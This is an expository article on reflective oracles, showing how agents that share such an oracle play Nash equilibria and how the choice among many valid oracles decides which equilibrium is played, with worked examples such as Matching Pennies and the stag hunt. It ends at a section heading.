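# Reflective oracles and equilibrium selection: why the oracle is not unique and what its choice decides

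## Predicting agents that predict you: games, paradox and the reflective oracle

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult the device themselves. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers a program's question in a single step, however hard the question is. Theorists use oracles to study what would follow if some limit on computing power were removed. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) used this one to study how perfectly rational agents could reason about a world that contains other agents just like them.

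Agents who share a reflective oracle and maximise their expected utility play a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory. But more than one oracle fits the definition, and many games have more than one equilibrium. The choice of oracle therefore determines in advance which equilibrium the agents play.

### Two programs that know each other's code

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic computer programs with unlimited time and memory, and each has a copy of the other's source code. Two programs can contain each other's source code, and Kleene's second recursion theorem shows how to write them.

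The two programs cannot both predict each other's choice correctly and act on the prediction to win. Since they are deterministic, the game has one definite outcome. If that outcome is two heads or two tails, the mismatcher has lost, so it either failed to predict the matcher's choice or failed to act on its prediction by switching. If the outcome is one of each, the same is true of the matcher.

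That shows only that the two cannot both succeed, but a small extension of the argument rules out a dependable method for either. Suppose the matcher had a procedure that correctly predicts any opponent from its source code. Then someone could write a mismatcher that runs a copy of the procedure on its own code and plays the opposite of the predicted move, so the procedure would fail against it. This kind of argument, called diagonalisation, also proves that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts.

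The obvious way to predict an opponent is to run its code, but if the opponent does the same, the simulation never finishes. The matcher simulates the mismatcher, which simulates the matcher, and so on, so none of the simulations ever returns an answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, a game of Matching Pennies in which Vizzini tries to deduce which of two cups holds the poison from what Westley will think that Vizzini thinks. The economist Ken Binmore had already made the general point in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a universal Turing machine (a program that can run any other program) can predict its opponents, but cannot do that and take part in the game at the same time.

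More computing power does not help, even in the form of a halting oracle, which reports whether any given ordinary program ever halts. A player with this oracle could learn the output of any ordinary program without simulating it, since "does this program halt with output 1?" is a question about halting. But a player that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle does not cover it. A stronger oracle could cover these players, but it would not cover players that consult the stronger oracle.

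In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered an oracle that reports the output of any machine with access to it, and gives an arbitrary answer if the machine runs forever. Such an oracle cannot exist, because a machine could query it for the machine's own output and then return the opposite. The application they had in mind was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain a second AIXI.

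### Mixed strategies and equilibria

Classical game theory escapes the circle in Matching Pennies by letting the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is an action played with certainty. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) also gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability earns that player as much as any action could, given the others' strategies.

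Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium by this test, in which both players play heads half the time. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability q, the matcher wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. When q is above 1/2, the matcher's only best reply is heads, but the mismatcher's only best reply to heads is tails, which would make q zero. A similar contradiction rules out q below 1/2, so q must be 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to the matcher. At equilibrium each player is indifferent between heads and tails, so its own payoffs give it no reason to mix in equal parts. The equilibrium probability is still 1/2 because the opponent could exploit any other value.

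Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, and many have several. In one of his examples, two players each choose between two options. Each receives 1 if they pick corresponding options and loses 10 if they do not. Both picking the first option is an equilibrium, and so is both picking the second. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin and receives −4.5 on average. In another of his examples, one equilibrium gives the players 1 and 2 and another gives them 2 and 1, so they prefer different equilibria. Nash remarked that empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of these, which his definition does not explain. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) had already noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, give the players the same expected payoffs.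 This need not hold in other games. Equilibrium selection is any rule or process that determines which of several equilibria the players end up in.

This solution is open to two objections as an account of reasoning agents. Fallenstein and colleagues object that it treats players as special objects. The theorist has to list the players explicitly to set up a game, whereas in the real world a player is a physical thing like a rock or a cloud, and an agent ought to be able to treat its opponents as part of its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues object that a Bayesian agent (one that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and acts on them) does not arrive at an equilibrium by its own standards of rationality, since it is not clear why such agents should come to play any particular one. The reflective oracle is mainly a reply to the first objection. It is much less obvious how well it replies to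 the second, because there are many oracles to choose from.

### The definition

The solution is to let the oracle randomize, as players do in mixed strategies. A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can flip coins, with any rational probability of heads, and put yes/no questions to an oracle O, whose answers may be random. Each query is a pair (M, p) of such a machine and a rational number between 0 and 1, and it represents the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For now, suppose that M always halts (strictly, with probability 1) and outputs either 0 or 1.

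Write P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with access to O, and P(O(M, p) = 1) for the probability that the oracle returns 1, meaning "yes", on the query (M, p). The oracle is reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every query:

P(M = 1) > p ⟹ P(O(M, p) = 1) = 1

P(M = 1) < p ⟹ P(O(M, p) = 0) = 1

The oracle always returns 1 if the true probability is above the threshold and always returns 0 if it is below. If the probability equals the threshold, neither condition applies, and the oracle may return 0, return 1, or randomize between them with any probability. Fallenstein and colleagues also call an oracle reflective on a set of queries if the conditions hold for every query in that set, even if they fail for others.

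Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they repeat the same question. A complete description of an oracle is therefore a very long table that lists, for each pair (M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1.

A machine can use such an oracle to estimate P(M = 1) to any desired precision without running M. It queries the oracle at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range of possible values each time. It generally cannot confirm that the probability equals some exact value, because the oracle's answer at that value may be random.

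### The liar machine

That one gap in the oracle's knowledge is enough to take the sting out of the paradox. Consider the machine that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the reverse:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

The machine M is a program version of "this sentence is false". Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1 on the query (M, 1/2). M outputs 1 exactly when the oracle returns 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − q.

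If q is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, so a reflective oracle must return 1 for certain. That makes q equal to 1, a contradiction. If q is greater than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2, so the oracle must return 0 for certain. That makes q equal to 0, another contradiction. So q must be 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random. As Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, every reflective oracle therefore answers 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2.

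The oracle gives a definite answer about the liar machine M at every threshold except the one M queries. It answers yes when asked whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.4, and no when asked about 0.6. Changing the threshold in M's query does not let the machine contradict the oracle. If M outputs 1 − O(M, p) for some other rational p, the same reasoning forces the oracle to return 1 with probability 1 − p, so M outputs 1 with probability p. This probability equals the new threshold, so the oracle is again not required to give a definite answer.

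### Why such an oracle exists

A single table of answers has to be correct for infinitely many machines at once, including many that query the oracle about each other, so resolving one paradox does not prove that a whole oracle exists. The proof that such a table exists is modeled on Nash's proof that equilibria exist.

In 1950 Nash considered the map that takes each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best replies to it. An equilibrium is a combination that belongs to its own set of best replies, which makes it a fixed point of the map. Nash proved that one exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a map that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a non-empty convex subset of that region. (A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.) If the map also has a closed graph, which roughly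 means that the relation between points and their assigned sets still holds in the limit, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it.

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to a pair of functions. The function query assigns to each (M, p) a proposed probability that the oracle returns 1, and eval assigns to each machine M a proposed probability that M outputs 1. At first, these proposals need not agree with each other or with anything else. A set-valued map f takes each pair (query, eval) to the set of all revised pairs (query′, eval′) that are correct responses to it.

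A correct response for the oracle's answers follows the definition of reflectivity. If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) must be 1. If eval(M) < p, it must be 0. If eval(M) = p, it can be any number from 0 to 1.

For the machines, the revision looks just one step ahead. The proof counts the contents of a machine's memory as part of the machine, so that a machine that has taken one step of computation is simply another machine. Then:

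- if M takes an ordinary deterministic step and becomes N, eval′(M) = eval(N);
- if M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, eval′(M) = r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′);
- if M puts a query to the oracle and becomes N on the answer 0 and N′ on the answer 1, eval′(M) = (1 − q) · eval(N) + q · eval(N′), where q is the value of query for that question;
- if M has halted with output 0 or 1, eval′(M) is that output.

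A fixed point of f is a pair that is a correct response to itself. Its eval values match what the machines do. Induction on the number of steps T shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps. If M halts, both bounds converge to the probability that M outputs 1 as T grows. Since the query values respond correctly to eval, they also respond correctly to the machines, so the oracle they describe is reflective.

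We now check the conditions of the theorem. The space of all pairs is a product of infinitely many copies of the interval from 0 to 1, so the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952. The image of each pair is non-empty and convex, because the permitted values for each oracle answer are 1 alone, 0 alone, or the entire interval. To show that the graph is closed, suppose a sequence of proposals converges to a limit in which eval(M) > p. Then eval(M) exceeds p from some point in the sequence onwards, so every revised answer from that point on is 1, and their limit is 1, as required. The case eval(M) < p is symmetrical, and the equations for the machines carry over directly to the limit.

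For the liar machine alone, the construction reduces to a single number, the probability q that the oracle returns 1. Given a proposed q, the revised answer is 1 if q is below 1/2, 0 if q is above 1/2, and anything from 0 to 1 if q is exactly 1/2. The graph is a flat line at height 1, a vertical drop at 1/2, and a flat line at height 0. A fixed point is where the graph crosses the diagonal, which happens once, halfway down the drop. The images are convex because the oracle may randomise, so every value on the vertical segment is allowed. A deterministic oracle would keep only the two ends of that segment, and the graph would jump over the diagonal without touching it.

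The proof gives slightly more than the definition requires. It replaces the condition for the answer 0 with a stronger one, under which the oracle must return 0 whenever M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. This changes nothing for machines that always halt, and it still gives sensible constraints for machines that may run forever. Those constraints are looser because the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 no longer have to add up to one.

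The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not limit how many there are. Nash's map has three in the game with the 10-point penalty, and although the liar machine allows only one consistent answer, other machines allow several. Leike and colleagues point out that the proof is also non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, so it does not show how to find an oracle. They provide a program whose successive guesses converge on a reflective oracle, though there is no known bound on the error at any stage. Their result implies that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles, which is a little surprising for a device that answers questions about what programs output. They attribute this to the oracle's random answers, which remove just enough information.

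### An agent built from one question

Given an oracle, a rational agent can be written as a very short program. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a model of its world. The model is a machine that takes an action as input, simulates what would happen if the agent took it, and returns the outcome. If the agent is uncertain about the world, the model first picks one of the agent's hypotheses at random, with the appropriate probability. This follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by the consequences they would bring about. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and u(0) and u(1) denote the expected utilities of the two actions.

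The agent cannot safely find u(0) and u(1) by running its model over and over and averaging. The model may contain other agents who are doing the same to it, and that is the infinite regress again. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

P(E = 1) = (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

and let the agent be the program

A = O(E, 1/2).

The formula turns a comparison into a probability. The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving gives a number between 0 and 1, which equals 1/2 when the two actions have equal utility. E runs the model once with each action, puts the two resulting utilities into the formula, and flips a coin with that bias. Averaged over the randomness in the model, the probability of a 1 equals the formula applied to the expected utilities, so E does not have to compute any expectations.

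If action 1 has the higher expected utility, P(E = 1) is greater than 1/2, so a reflective oracle returns 1 and the agent takes action 1. If action 0 is better, P(E = 1) is less than 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes action 0. The converse also holds, so the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the single query (E, 1/2).

In an example from the same paper, action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns it $15. If utility is dollars divided by 20, then u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75. This gives P(E = 1) = 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then the better of those with action 2, and so on.

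The agent deliberates only by making one call to the oracle. Because it always halts, other agents can safely include it in their models of the world, and no agent has to run another agent's reasoning to the end. The regress instead becomes a requirement that all the oracle's answers be consistent with each other, and the fixed-point theorem has already shown that some set of answers meets it.

If the two actions are equally good, P(E = 1) is exactly 1/2 and the conditions do not constrain the oracle's answer. Both actions maximise expected utility, so the agent is rational whichever it takes, and the oracle's answer determines which it takes. This hardly matters for an agent alone in its world, but it matters a good deal when there are other agents, because how the oracle breaks one agent's tie can change which action is best for another.

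Matching Pennies shows how. Let both players be agents of this kind, let action 1 be heads, and give the winner utility 1 and the loser 0. Write s for the probability that the matcher plays heads and t for the probability that the mismatcher does. Putting the payoffs into the formula gives P(E = 1) = t for the matcher's machine and P(E = 1) = 1 − s for the mismatcher's. So the oracle makes the matcher copy the mismatcher's more likely move, and makes the mismatcher play the opposite of the matcher's more likely move. Together the two agents form a liar machine, and the only consistent solution is s = t = 1/2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, because agents built this way play one in any such game. The randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers, since neither program flips a coin to choose its move.

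## Why more than one oracle meets the definition

The liar machine and Matching Pennies each have only one consistent set of answers, but every reflective oracle's table also contains entries that could have been different. This can happen because a machine's probability equals the threshold, because an answer makes itself true, or because a machine runs forever without giving an output.

### Ties

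Let C be a machine that flips a fair coin and outputs the result. It never consults the oracle, so P(C = 1) is 1/2 whichever oracle we use. The oracle may therefore return 1 on the query (C, 1/2) with any probability x from 0 to 1. Each value of x belongs to a different oracle, so there are uncountably many oracles.

All these oracles agree about how C behaves, but the choice of x affects other machines that consult the oracle about C. The machine N = O(C, 1/2) outputs 1 with probability x, so an oracle with x = 0.3 and an oracle with x = 0.8 must give different answers about N. Changing one entry of a reflective table therefore requires changing others. If x changes, the answers about N have to change, then the answers about machines that query the oracle about N, and so on. The extension theorem below guarantees that a consistent table exists for every x, though it isn't obvious that this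 process ever ends in one.

### Answers that make themselves true

A small change to the liar machine gives a machine that does whatever the oracle predicts:

M = O(M, 1/2)

Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1 on (M, 1/2). Since M outputs the oracle's answer, P(M = 1) is also q. If q is greater than 1/2, a reflective oracle must return 1 for certain, so q is 1. If q is less than 1/2, the oracle must return 0 for certain, so q is 0. If q is exactly 1/2, the probability equals the threshold and the conditions allow any answer, including a fair coin flip. So P(M = 1) can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The first two cases led to contradictions for the liar machine, but they are consistent here.

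The graph of revised answers against proposed answers is flat at 0 until the proposal reaches 1/2, rises vertically to 1, and stays there. It therefore meets the diagonal at the same three solutions, one at each end and one halfway up the vertical part.

The three kinds of oracle disagree about M at other thresholds too:

| P(M = 1) | Answer to (M, 0.3) | Answer to (M, 1/2) | Answer to (M, 0.7) |
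|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1/2 | yes | yes or no, with equal probability | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |

None of these oracles is mistaken, because what M does depends on which oracle it consults. The definition of reflectivity also has no rule that scores predictions for accuracy. Such a rule could rank the two certain answers above the coin flip.

Less extreme machines can also have several solutions. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then outputs 1 with probability a if the answer is yes and b if the answer is no. When b < p < a, the machine follows the prediction strongly enough to cross the threshold, and there are three solutions: the oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or randomise so that the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly p. With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the machine's probability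 of outputting 1 is 0.8, 0.1 or 0.5 respectively, and in the last case the oracle returns 1 with probability 4/7. When a < p < b, the machine works against the prediction, as the liar does, and only the randomised solution is left. If a and b are both above p, the answer is yes, and if both are below p, the answer is no.

### Machines that never halt

So far every machine has halted. For a machine M that may run forever, the conditions from the existence proof say that the oracle must return 1 if P(M = 1) > p and 0 if P(M = 0) > 1 − p. Suppose a machine T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must return 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5. Between 0.3 and 0.5, neither condition applies.

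The literature has two ways of handling this gap. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) follows Wyeth and colleagues in requiring a single cutoff q in the gap. The oracle returns 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above it, and may randomise only at q. If q is 0.45, the oracle answers as it would for a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55. T runs forever with probability 0.2, and the cutoff assigns 0.15 of that to the output 1 and 0.05 to the output 0. This assignment is the completion of T. For a machine that always runs forever, q can be anything from 0 to 1. Two such machines can have different completions because the oracle answers questions about programs, not about their output distributions.

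Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, which lets the oracle randomise anywhere in the gap. For T, it could return 1 with probability 0.2 at the threshold 0.35 and with probability 0.9 at the threshold 0.45. A binary search for the cutoff may then end at a different point each time, so Leike and colleagues define the completed probability of a 1 as the average of these end points. Wyeth and colleagues call the stricter kind "step" reflective oracles. The two definitions agree about machines that always halt, since those have no gap. Step oracles exist because the fixed-point proof produces them, with eval(M) as the cutoff for M.

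The cutoff matters when machines have more than two possible outputs. With two, the probability of a 1 determines the probability of a 0, but with three outputs a, b and c, the oracle needs a separate number for each. For a machine that runs forever, an oracle that only had to respect the bounds for each output separately could answer that a and b each have probability above 0.9. The step definition rules this out by requiring one cutoff per output, with the cutoffs adding up to 1.

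### From a few answers to a whole oracle

Each of these examples fixes a few entries and assumes that the rest can be filled in consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues support this assumption by proving that, for any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and gives the same answers as O on every query outside R. The proof is the fixed-point argument for the existence of reflective oracles, except that it holds the entries outside R constant at their values in O. Constant entries trivially satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so a fixed point still exists.

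The theorem does not guarantee that O′ is right about the queries outside R, even if O was. O′ changes the answers inside R, so a machine outside R that consults the oracle on one of those queries may behave differently, and the old answer about it may become false.

This can't happen if the answers we want to keep concern a closed set of queries, meaning a set whose machines consult the oracle only on queries in that set. Let S be a closed set, let O be reflective on S, and let R contain every query outside S. The theorem gives an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and agrees with O on S. Because S is closed and the two oracles agree on it, its machines behave exactly as before. The old answers about them are therefore still correct, so O′ is reflective on every query. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis. They state the result for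 closed sets of machines and fix the answers about each machine at all thresholds together, which preserves the cutoffs of a step oracle.

An example shows why the set has to be closed. Let K be a machine that always outputs 1, and let N′ = O(K, 1/2). If an oracle returns 0 on every query, N′ always outputs 0, so the answer 0 on (N′, 1/2) is correct and the oracle is reflective on the set containing just that query. But no reflective oracle gives this answer. A reflective oracle must return 1 on (K, 1/2), so N′ must output 1, and the oracle must return 1 on (N′, 1/2). The set is not closed because it omits (K, 1/2), the query that N′ makes, and the answer on (N′, 1/2) depended on the oracle's wrong answer to that query.

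The earlier examples are all closed, because C and the looping machine make no queries and M queries the oracle only about itself. Any union of closed sets is also closed, so we can independently choose the tie-breaking probability for C, one of the three solutions for M, and the completion of the looping machine, and some reflective oracle will match all three choices. The same method can give an oracle that realises any chosen equilibrium of a game.

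### What machines can compute with different oracles

Because we can complete machines arbitrarily, we can put any information into a reflective oracle. Let ν be a probability measure on infinite sequences of bits, and let ν(1 | x) be the probability that the next bit is 1 after the finite string x. Take a machine that runs forever on every input string x and never consults the oracle. This machine forms a closed set by itself, so we can set its cutoff for each x to ν(1 | x). The extension theorem then gives a full reflective oracle with these cutoffs. A machine with access to that oracle can find ν(1 | x) to any precision by binary search. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every measure is computable with some reflective oracle.

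No single oracle makes every measure computable, because there are uncountably many measures but only countably many programs, and with a given oracle each program's completion is one measure.

Ties would serve the same purpose as looping machines. If each string x has its own fair-coin machine, and the oracle returns 1 at that machine's tie with probability ν(1 | x), then a machine that reads x and makes the corresponding query outputs 1 with that same probability. Restricting queries to machines that halt would therefore still leave this enormous range of oracles.

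Some reflective oracles can therefore contain far more information than others. Let ν give probability 1 to a single sequence whose nth bit records whether the nth ordinary program halts. A reflective oracle that makes this ν computable can be a halting oracle for ordinary programs. This is consistent with the result of Leike and colleagues that reflective oracles are not halting oracles, because they showed that no single program decides halting correctly with *every* reflective oracle.

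All reflective oracles have the estimable measures in common. A measure is estimable if an ordinary program, with no oracle, can approximate the probability of any finite string to any requested precision. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for every estimable measure there is one machine that produces it with every reflective oracle. The machine estimates the conditional probabilities of the next bit and samples from them. After a string of probability zero, the calculation would divide by zero and the machine may run forever. The oracle then completes the machine arbitrarily, but this doesn't affect the measure because such strings never occur.

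The union of the classes of measures computable under different reflective oracles contains every measure. The intersection of these classes contains the estimable measures, but Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether it contains any others.

Kusum uses one fixed oracle throughout, but two of its results give a way to compare oracles. First, anything computable from the forecasts of a measure in an oracle's class is also in that class. Second, each class contains a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every measure in it. To construct this predictor, Kusum starts with one that predicts about as well as any measure in the class and changes its forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each changed forecast stores one conditional probability r of one measure, as 1/3 + r/3. No infinite sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the changes affect at most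 one prediction along any sequence.

Together, the results imply that machines with an oracle O′ can compute every measure computable with O if and only if they can compute this predictor for O. This single measure therefore determines which measures are computable with O.

### A search that finds one oracle

The program by Leike and colleagues that converges on a reflective oracle is a search through finite tables, which they call partial oracles. Wyeth and colleagues adapt it to step oracles and correct some of the error margins. The basic search works as follows:

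1. List all possible queries in a fixed order. A partial oracle of level k is a table of answers to the first k queries, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Test the table by running each machine in the first k queries for k steps, on every combination of coin flips. When a machine consults the oracle, use the table's probabilities for the answers 1 and 0, but reduce each by 2⁻ᵏ. In the remaining cases, stop the machine without an output. Do the same if it makes a query that is not in the table. This gives cautious lower estimates of how often each machine outputs 1 and 0. Reject the table if these estimates already prove that one of its answers is wrong.
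3. If the table passes, extend it to level k + 1 by adding an answer to the next query. The old answers may change, but by no more than 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.
4. If no extension passes, go back a level and try a different table.

The step version adds tests for the cutoffs. As the threshold rises, the probability that the oracle returns 1 must not increase, and it can lie strictly between 0 and 1 at no more than one threshold in the table. Further tests check that the cutoffs for the different outputs can add up to 1.

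A full reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a table that passes at every level, so the search has at least one endless path. Each level has only finitely many tables, so the search eventually stops revising its choice at level 1, later at level 2, and so on. Along the path that remains, the permitted change in each answer halves at every level, so each answer converges. The lower estimates rise towards the machines' true output probabilities, so if an answer in the limit violated reflectivity, some table on the path would have failed its test. The limit is therefore a reflective oracle.

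Someone who stops the search can read the current table but can't tell whether the search would later have abandoned it, so the oracle is limit-computable but not estimable. Leike and colleagues describe their proof as constructive, but it still relies on the earlier fixed-point theorem to guarantee that an endless path exists.

The search produces one oracle, but every reflective oracle is the limit of some path, since we can round any of them in the same way. The order in which the search tries the tables determines which one it finds. Suppose the first query on the list is (M, 1/2), where M is the machine that does what the oracle predicts. The first table has a single entry, which can be 0, 1/2 or 1. (Both papers count two possible first tables, but the grid they define allows three.) If the search always tries lower values first, it settles on an oracle with P(M = 1) = 0, and if it tries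 higher values first, it settles on one with P(M = 1) = 1. If it starts at 1/2 and first tries to keep that entry unchanged, it settles on one with P(M = 1) = 1/2. All three are consistent, so no test ever rejects them.

The search eventually rejects an inconsistent choice. If the entry for (M, 1/2) is 1/4 at level 3, later changes can only move it to a limit between 1/8 and 3/8, and none of the three solutions is in that range. The tables can still pass for a while if M does not finish within k steps. Once the runs are long enough for M to finish, the estimates show that it outputs 0 more than half the time. The table's answer must then be exactly 0, which the entry can no longer reach, so the search has to backtrack.

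The order of the list of queries matters as well. Take two machines that each do the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the other:

A = 1 − O(B, 1/2)

B = 1 − O(A, 1/2)

There are three solutions: A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1, or both output 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose (A, 1/2) and (B, 1/2) are the first two queries, and the search tries lower values first. If A's query comes first, its entry settles at 0, so A outputs 0 and B must output 1. If B's query comes first, the outputs are reversed. The machines are symmetric and differ only in their place on the list, which depends on how we encode programs as strings, so changing the programming language could swap A and B.

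## How an oracle fixes an equilibrium in every game

The machines A and B, which each do the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the other, behave like two players in a game where both win if they choose differently. That game has three Nash equilibria, which are the three solutions for A and B. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that when each agent chooses by making one call to the oracle, the consistent sets of answers are exactly the Nash equilibria.

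### Why the agents play an equilibrium

Suppose n agents each choose action 0 or action 1. A world program F takes the n actions and returns an outcome, and it may flip coins or consult the oracle along the way. Agent i's model of its world is F with the agent's own action filled in by hand and the other agents' programs running as usual. The machine Eᵢ uses this model to compare the two actions, as E did for a single agent, and agent i is the program

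Aᵢ = O(Eᵢ, 1/2).

With two agents, E₁ runs A₂, and A₂ queries the oracle about E₂, which runs A₁. Each agent stops after one oracle call, so every run still finishes as long as F does.

Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. These n probabilities are also mixed strategies in an ordinary game, where player i's payoff for any combination of actions is the expected utility of the outcome F returns. The theorem is that they form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if the oracle is reflective on the n queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

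To prove it, take one player i and let vᵢ(a) be the expected payoff of action a against the other players' mixed strategies. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so when Eᵢ runs the other agents, their actions are independent random draws with the probabilities sⱼ, just as in the game. The model's average utility for action a is therefore vᵢ(a), and the formula for E gives

P(Eᵢ = 1) = (vᵢ(1) − vᵢ(0) + 1)/2.

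That leaves three cases:

| Player i's payoffs | P(Eᵢ = 1) | sᵢ if the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2) | sᵢ if player i makes a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| vᵢ(1) > vᵢ(0) | above 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| vᵢ(1) < vᵢ(0) | below 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| vᵢ(1) = vᵢ(0) | 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row. So the oracle is reflective on all n queries exactly when every player makes a best reply, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

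The proof requires the oracle's answers to separate calls to be independent. Suppose instead that the oracle drew one answer to each query and gave it to everyone who asked. In Matching Pennies, the mismatcher could then make the matcher's query, learn the matcher's move, and choose the opposite. It would win every time, even if the matcher randomised. With independent calls, the answer the mismatcher gets carries no information about the matcher's move.

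### An oracle for any chosen equilibrium

The theorem shows that every reflective oracle makes the agents play some equilibrium, but not yet that every equilibrium has an oracle. To show this for a game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, we first rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't change any player's preferences. We let F return the list of actions and give each agent a table of its payoffs. Then Eᵢ consults the oracle only when it runs the other agents, so its only queries are (Eⱼ, 1/2) for the other players j. The n queries, one for each player, therefore form a closed set.

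For any equilibrium (s₁, …, sₙ) of the game, we can start with a table that returns 1 with probability sᵢ on each query (Eᵢ, 1/2). Since the strategies form an equilibrium, this table is reflective on the n queries by the theorem. This set of queries is closed, so the extension theorem lets us complete the table without making these answers wrong. The result is a reflective oracle with which the agents play the chosen equilibrium. *Topological truth predicates* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2014) contains an early form of the extension theorem that uses sentences of set theory in place of programs. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Benya_Fallenstein, 2015) contains another, which covers machines that output long strings of bits. Both posts give the link with Nash equilibria as the reason for proving the stronger theorem.

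The payoffs must be rational, but the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational because an oracle may return 1 with any real probability. The restriction on payoffs is mild, because a program can toss a coin with any computable bias by generating random binary digits and comparing them with the digits of the bias until the two differ.

Rock Paper Scissors shows how the construction extends to more than two actions. The agent first compares rock with paper, then compares scissors with whichever it chose. In the game's only equilibrium, both players use each move a third of the time, so both comparisons are ties. The oracle produces this equilibrium if it breaks the first tie evenly and picks scissors in the second with probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 each for rock and paper.

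If F consults the oracle about other matters, the payoffs can depend on the oracle. For instance, player 1 might win a prize only if the oracle returns 1 on the fair-coin query (C, 1/2). The theorem still holds for each oracle, but different oracles then give the agents different games. To reach a chosen equilibrium of a chosen game, we first have to fix the answers that determine the payoffs.

### A stag hunt with three solutions

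In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between hunting a stag (action 1) and catching a hare (action 0). Catching the stag requires both hunters, so action 1 has a payoff of 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, so action 0 always has a payoff of 3/4.

Suppose an agent's partner hunts the stag with probability s. Then u(1) = s and u(0) = 3/4, and the formula gives

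P(E = 1) = (s − 3/4 + 1)/2 = s/2 + 1/8.

This equals 1/2 when s = 3/4. A reflective oracle therefore makes the agent hunt the stag if its partner's probability of hunting the stag is above 3/4, and hunt a hare if it is below. At exactly 3/4, the oracle may make the agent do either.

The same rule applies to the partner. If one agent hunts the stag with probability above 3/4, the other must hunt it for certain, and then so must the first. If one agent's probability is below 3/4, the other must go for a hare, and again so must the first. The only other possibility is that both probabilities are exactly 3/4. So the two agents always have the same probability s, and it has three consistent values:

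| s | P(E = 1) | Oracle's answer to each agent's query | Expected payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | always 0 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 with probability 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 5/8 | always 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, the agents hunt the stag together 9/16 of the time, both catch hares 1/16 of the time, and otherwise one hunts the stag alone and gets nothing. On average, they do no better than if they had both always hunted hares.

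Both agents do best with the oracle in the last row, but the definition of reflectivity does not mention payoffs. Hunting the stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium (better for everyone), and catching hares is the risk-dominant one (safer for a player unsure of the other). A reflective oracle may produce either. With the s = 0 oracle, an agent cannot do better by switching to the stag on its own, because it would get nothing.

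### Why two oracles cannot be averaged

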